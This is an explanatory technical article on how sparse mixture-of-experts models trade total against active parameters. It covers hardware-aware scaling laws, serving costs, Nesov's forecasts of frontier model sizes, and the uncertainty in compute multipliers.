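The team combined a new scaling law with a model of these costs. The law comes from about 150 training runs with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total:

L = 8.46/P^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 · P^0.170 · G^0.951) + 0.313

P is total parameters, D is training tokens, S is the share of parameters that are inactive, and G is granularity as Krajewski and colleagues define it. The typical error was 0.008 on the runs with the most active parameters, which the team held out of the fit.

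For a fixed active size and token count, raising S adds stored parameters, which lowers the first term but raises the third and fourth. The reduction in the first term was larger than the increase in the other two throughout the tested range. If the only constraint is a FLOP budget, the best design under the law is therefore always the sparsest one the data cover, with 98.5% of parameters inactive and a total-to-active parameter ratio of about 67.

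The printed coefficients also imply that the benefit shrinks as models grow. With G at 4, raising the ratio from 8 to 30 lowers the predicted loss by 0.05 for a model with 1 billion active parameters, but by only 0.002 for one with 1.3 trillion. More training tokens would not change this, because the data term doesn't depend on sparsity. These predictions are weak evidence about very large models, since 1.3 trillion is nearly 500 times the largest active size in the fit. The team also reports that the runs determine only two of the coefficients individually, the exponents on D and G.

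To price hardware, the method works through each candidate design in turn:

1. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the length of the run, which gives the most computation the cluster could do.
2. It estimates how long one training step would take, using timings of real operations on the same chips. It tries many ways of dividing the model among the chips, drops those that don't fit in memory and keeps the fastest.
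3. The resulting utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into computation the model needs, determines how many tokens the design can train on in the time available.
4. The scaling law predicts the loss for that token count, and the design with the lowest loss wins.

The average error in predicted utilisation was between 9% and 13% for models of 0.7 to 18 billion active parameters.

Accounting for hardware this way changes the recommended design. Under the scaling law alone, the best design for a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOPs had 98.5% of its parameters inactive. Using that budget on 32 chips in five days requires about 11% utilisation, which no design with more than 96% of its parameters inactive could reach. On that cluster, the best design had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the 98.5% design.

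In a larger search, for 256 chips over 20 days, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters out of about 330 billion, a total-to-active ratio of 23. It would use 36% fewer FLOPs than the design that made the fullest use of the chips and still reach a lower loss. When the team varied the run from 10 to 40 days and the cluster from 128 to 1,024 chips, the best ratio stayed between about 12 and 27, with no trend as budgets grew. Ludziejewski and colleagues, who limited memory but not time on the chips, had found that the best number of experts falls as budgets grow.

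Accounting for hardware costs moved the best ratio from 67, the largest in the data, to about 12 to 27. Four real training runs on 64 chips suggest that the true shift may be smaller.

| Experts per layer | G | Total parameters | Active parameters | Ratio | Predicted utilisation | Measured utilisation, relative to the best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 | 66B | 7.3B | 9 | 23.3% | 1.00 |
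| 32 | 4 | 66B | 8.5B | 8 | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| 128 | 4 | 250B | 8.5B | 29 | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 128 | 8 | 126B | 5.6B | 23 | 11.6% | 0.69 |

The method ranked the four configurations correctly but exaggerated the differences between them. The second and third rows differ only in the number of experts. The method predicted that raising the ratio from 8 to 29 would cut utilisation by 36%, but the actual drop was 8%. If the method generally overestimates how much sparsity reduces utilisation, the best ratios are higher than it reports.

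Sarkar and colleagues present the last two rows as evidence that comparing models by hardware time instead of FLOPs can reverse their ranking. The 126B model had a lower loss than the 250B model for the same FLOPs up to about 10^22 FLOPs, but the 250B model overtook it much earlier when compared by hardware time. The 250B model is sparser, so this reversal reflects the extra hardware time that narrow experts take. The researchers add that their training software was fairly basic and that better software could change the best expert width.

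### Serving speed

Idle parameters also affect the cost of running a finished model. In December 2024, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated this effect separately for two stages of answering a request. In the first stage, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. Arithmetic accounts for most of the cost of this stage, so a sparse model costs about as much to run as a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

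In the second stage, decoding, the model generates one token at a time. Fast replies require small batches, because large ones spend too long moving data between chips. On Nvidia's H100 chip, reading the parameters from memory takes longer than the arithmetic once a batch falls below about 300 tokens. Together, the tokens in a batch use most of the experts, so the chips have to read most of the model, and the advantage of having few active parameters per token disappears.

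Epoch AI worked through the costs for OpenAI's GPT-4, assuming it has 1.8 trillion parameters and uses two of its 16 experts per token.

| Cost | Size of the dense model with the same cost |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275B |
| Reading parameters from memory | 1,800B |
| Number of layers, each of which adds a network delay | 400B |
| Data sent between chips | 635B |

For fast decoding with short prompts, the estimate leaves out arithmetic and takes a geometric mean of the other three factors, giving memory a weight of one half and the remaining two a quarter each. The result is about 950 billion parameters, roughly half of GPT-4's total. For other models, the rule divides the total parameter count by E^0.44/K^0.63, where E is the number of experts and K the number in use. A model with an E/K ratio of 8 then costs about as much to run as a dense model half its size, and one with a ratio of 4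 costs about as much as a dense model 65% of its size.

The weights reflect a judgement about which costs matter most. The rule assumes a few wide experts, so it is less certain for recent models with hundreds of narrow ones. It doesn't apply to long prompts, where the attention layers account for most of the cost.

### Turning parameters into effective compute

Few developers of closed models publish parameter counts, so forecasters infer them. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated GPT-4o's size from its price and speed. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens, while GPT-4 Turbo managed at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30. Erdil concluded that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters but said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Epoch AI considers a model's speed a better guide to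 its total parameters than to its active ones, because fast decoding depends heavily on memory.

The other approach is to estimate the training compute from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. The forecaster divides this compute between active parameters and training tokens to get the active parameter count, then multiplies that count by an assumed ratio of total to active parameters to get the total. To compare models with different ratios, the forecaster multiplies the training compute by the efficiency leverage. This gives the effective compute, the amount a dense model would need to perform as well.

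Vladimir Nesov used this approach in a 2026 projection on the forum LessWrong. He assumed three months of pretraining at 40% of the chips' peak speed. Based on published results, he took 40 tokens per parameter as the best ratio for dense models. He assumed that 8x sparsity is worth three times the compute and requires three times as many tokens per active parameter, which gives 120. For 30x sparsity he assumed a factor of six for both, which gives 240 tokens per active parameter.

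He estimated 1.3 × 10^27 training FLOPs for 2026. With 120 training tokens per active parameter, the 6ND formula gives √(1.3 × 10^27 / (6 × 120)), or about 1.3 trillion active parameters. The model would train on 160 trillion tokens and store about 10 trillion parameters.

| Year | Training compute (FLOPs) | Ratio | Tokens wanted | Active parameters | Total parameters | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
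| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8 | 160T | 1.3T | 10T | 1 |
| 2027 | 6 × 10^27 | 8 | 350T | 3.8T | 30T | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 30 | 900T | 7.9T | 240T | 2.1 |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30 | 3,000T | 48T | 1,400T | 3.9 |

All these figures are Nesov's estimates. He expects higher ratios from 2028 because chips will by then have enough fast memory to serve much larger models. He calculates that the largest model able to generate 80 tokens per second will grow from 20 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 442 trillion in 2028.

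In Nesov's forecast, models from 2027 on need more text than exists, which he assumes is 200 trillion tokens of unique data. He splits any shortfall evenly between repeating the data and enlarging the model. In 2028 the shortfall is a factor of 4.5, so the model is 2.1 times larger than it would be with unlimited text and trains on the same text 2.1 times. He took the even split from a May 2026 paper that he says only "vaguely" suggests it.

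The table also shows that total parameters can be misleading. The 2028 model is 24 times the size of the 2026 one, so if both were dense and trained on tokens in proportion to their size, it would need 24², or 576, times the compute. Nesov forecasts a 15-fold increase. Greater sparsity doubles that to 30, and he guesses that the data shortage reduces it to about 20.

Most of the doubling would remain after utilisation losses if the Amazon measurements carry over to larger clusters. The middle two runs in that test had ratios close to 8 and 30, and the 8% loss in utilisation would reduce a gain of 2 to about 1.85. The predicted loss of 36% would reduce it to 1.3.

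### Where the multipliers come from

Nesov cites a January 2025 paper for the factors of three and six, and his description matches the one by Abnar and colleagues. That paper doesn't state either number. He appears to have read them off two charts in its appendix, one showing loss against sparsity at several budgets and the other showing the best active size.

Their fitted formula gives somewhat different answers. At 10^20 FLOPs, a dense model needs about 4 times the compute to match a sparse model with one in eight experts active, and about 8 times to match one with one in 30 active. The second figure is still twice the first, as in Nesov's projection, but the best number of tokens per active parameter rises only about 2.4 and 3.3 times, respectively. If that held in 2028, the best number of training tokens for the model would be about 660 trillion instead of 900 trillion, and the token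 shortage would reduce the gain by less.

In the joint scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues, token needs with 32 experts rise about 6.5 times at 10^20 FLOPs and 2.4 times at 10^22. The assumption that token needs rise in proportion to the multiplier is therefore the least secure part of the projection, and it determines how much of the benefit remains when text runs short.

Two further problems affect both factors:

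- **Definition.** Abnar and colleagues count inactive experts, while Nesov counts total and active parameters. In their designs, a parameter ratio of 8 takes about ten experts for each active one, and a ratio of 30 takes about forty. Reading the chart at 8 and 30 therefore slightly understates the multipliers.
- **Scale.** Their largest budget was 10^21 FLOPs, more than a million times smaller than Nesov's figure for 2026.

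Nesov also said that, on the chart, infinite sparsity seems to give an infinite compute multiplier. Another commenter replied that this may be trivial, because with unlimited data a developer could build a lookup table that maps every question to its answer and needs almost no computation. The same would be true of any learning method combined with such a table, so the limit would not be evidence about real neural networks.

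The objection holds in the limit of complete sparsity, but it doesn't undermine the multipliers at 8x and 30x, which are within the range of sparsity at which Abnar and colleagues trained models. It is a reason not to extend the curve much further. Sarkar and colleagues likewise decline to claim that their trend continues that far.

A different commenter argued that the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute even for dense models, which would make the data shortage worse than Nesov expects. After the exchange, the commenter became more open to lower sparsity in the models that are shortest of data, but pointed out that nobody outside the companies knows how much text those companies have.

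### One model, three answers

Nesov's 2026 model has 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters. The dense model it would match depends heavily on the method. The next table gives the matching dense model under three methods and the compute needed to train each dense model on the same 160 trillion tokens.

| Method | Equivalent dense model | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every parameter | 10T | 9.6 × 10^27 |
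| Apply the 2022 cutoff of 937 billion | 1.3T | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Apply the 3x multiplier | 4T | 3.9 × 10^27 |

The first answer assumes that an idle parameter is worth as much as an active one. None of the matched comparisons supports this.

The second answer applies the 2022 cutoff as stated. At 1.3 trillion parameters the model is past the cutoff, so only its active parameters count. This answer depends on training length, because the law describes models trained on about 130 billion tokens and Nesov's model would train on about 1,200 times as many. It also extrapolates to a model with a thousand times as many active parameters as the largest one in the fit.

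The third assumes that a multiplier taken from experiments at or below 10^21 FLOPs still holds at 10^27. If the multiplier grows with compute, the answer could be much higher. The leverage formula of Tian and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 7.6 at this budget for a model with one expert in eight active. The model would then be close to a dense one with the same 10 trillion total parameters, which is about the highest plausible answer. If the benefit instead shrinks with active size even when tokens are plentiful, as the Amazon law implies, the answer falls towards 1.3 trillion.

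The third answer is the most reasonable because it at least comes from comparisons at equal training compute, but it could still be too high or too low by a factor of two or more.

None of the three describes the cost of running the model. By Epoch AI's rule, the model would cost about as much to run as a dense model with 5 trillion parameters when writing fast replies to short prompts, and about as much as one with 1.3 trillion when reading prompts.

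The estimate of training compute may be a larger source of error than the multiplier. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs and that public estimates have typically been too high. backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement, that the figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most". With 10^26 FLOPs, Nesov's method would give a model with about 370 billion active and 3 trillion total parameters, less than a third of the size in the worked example.
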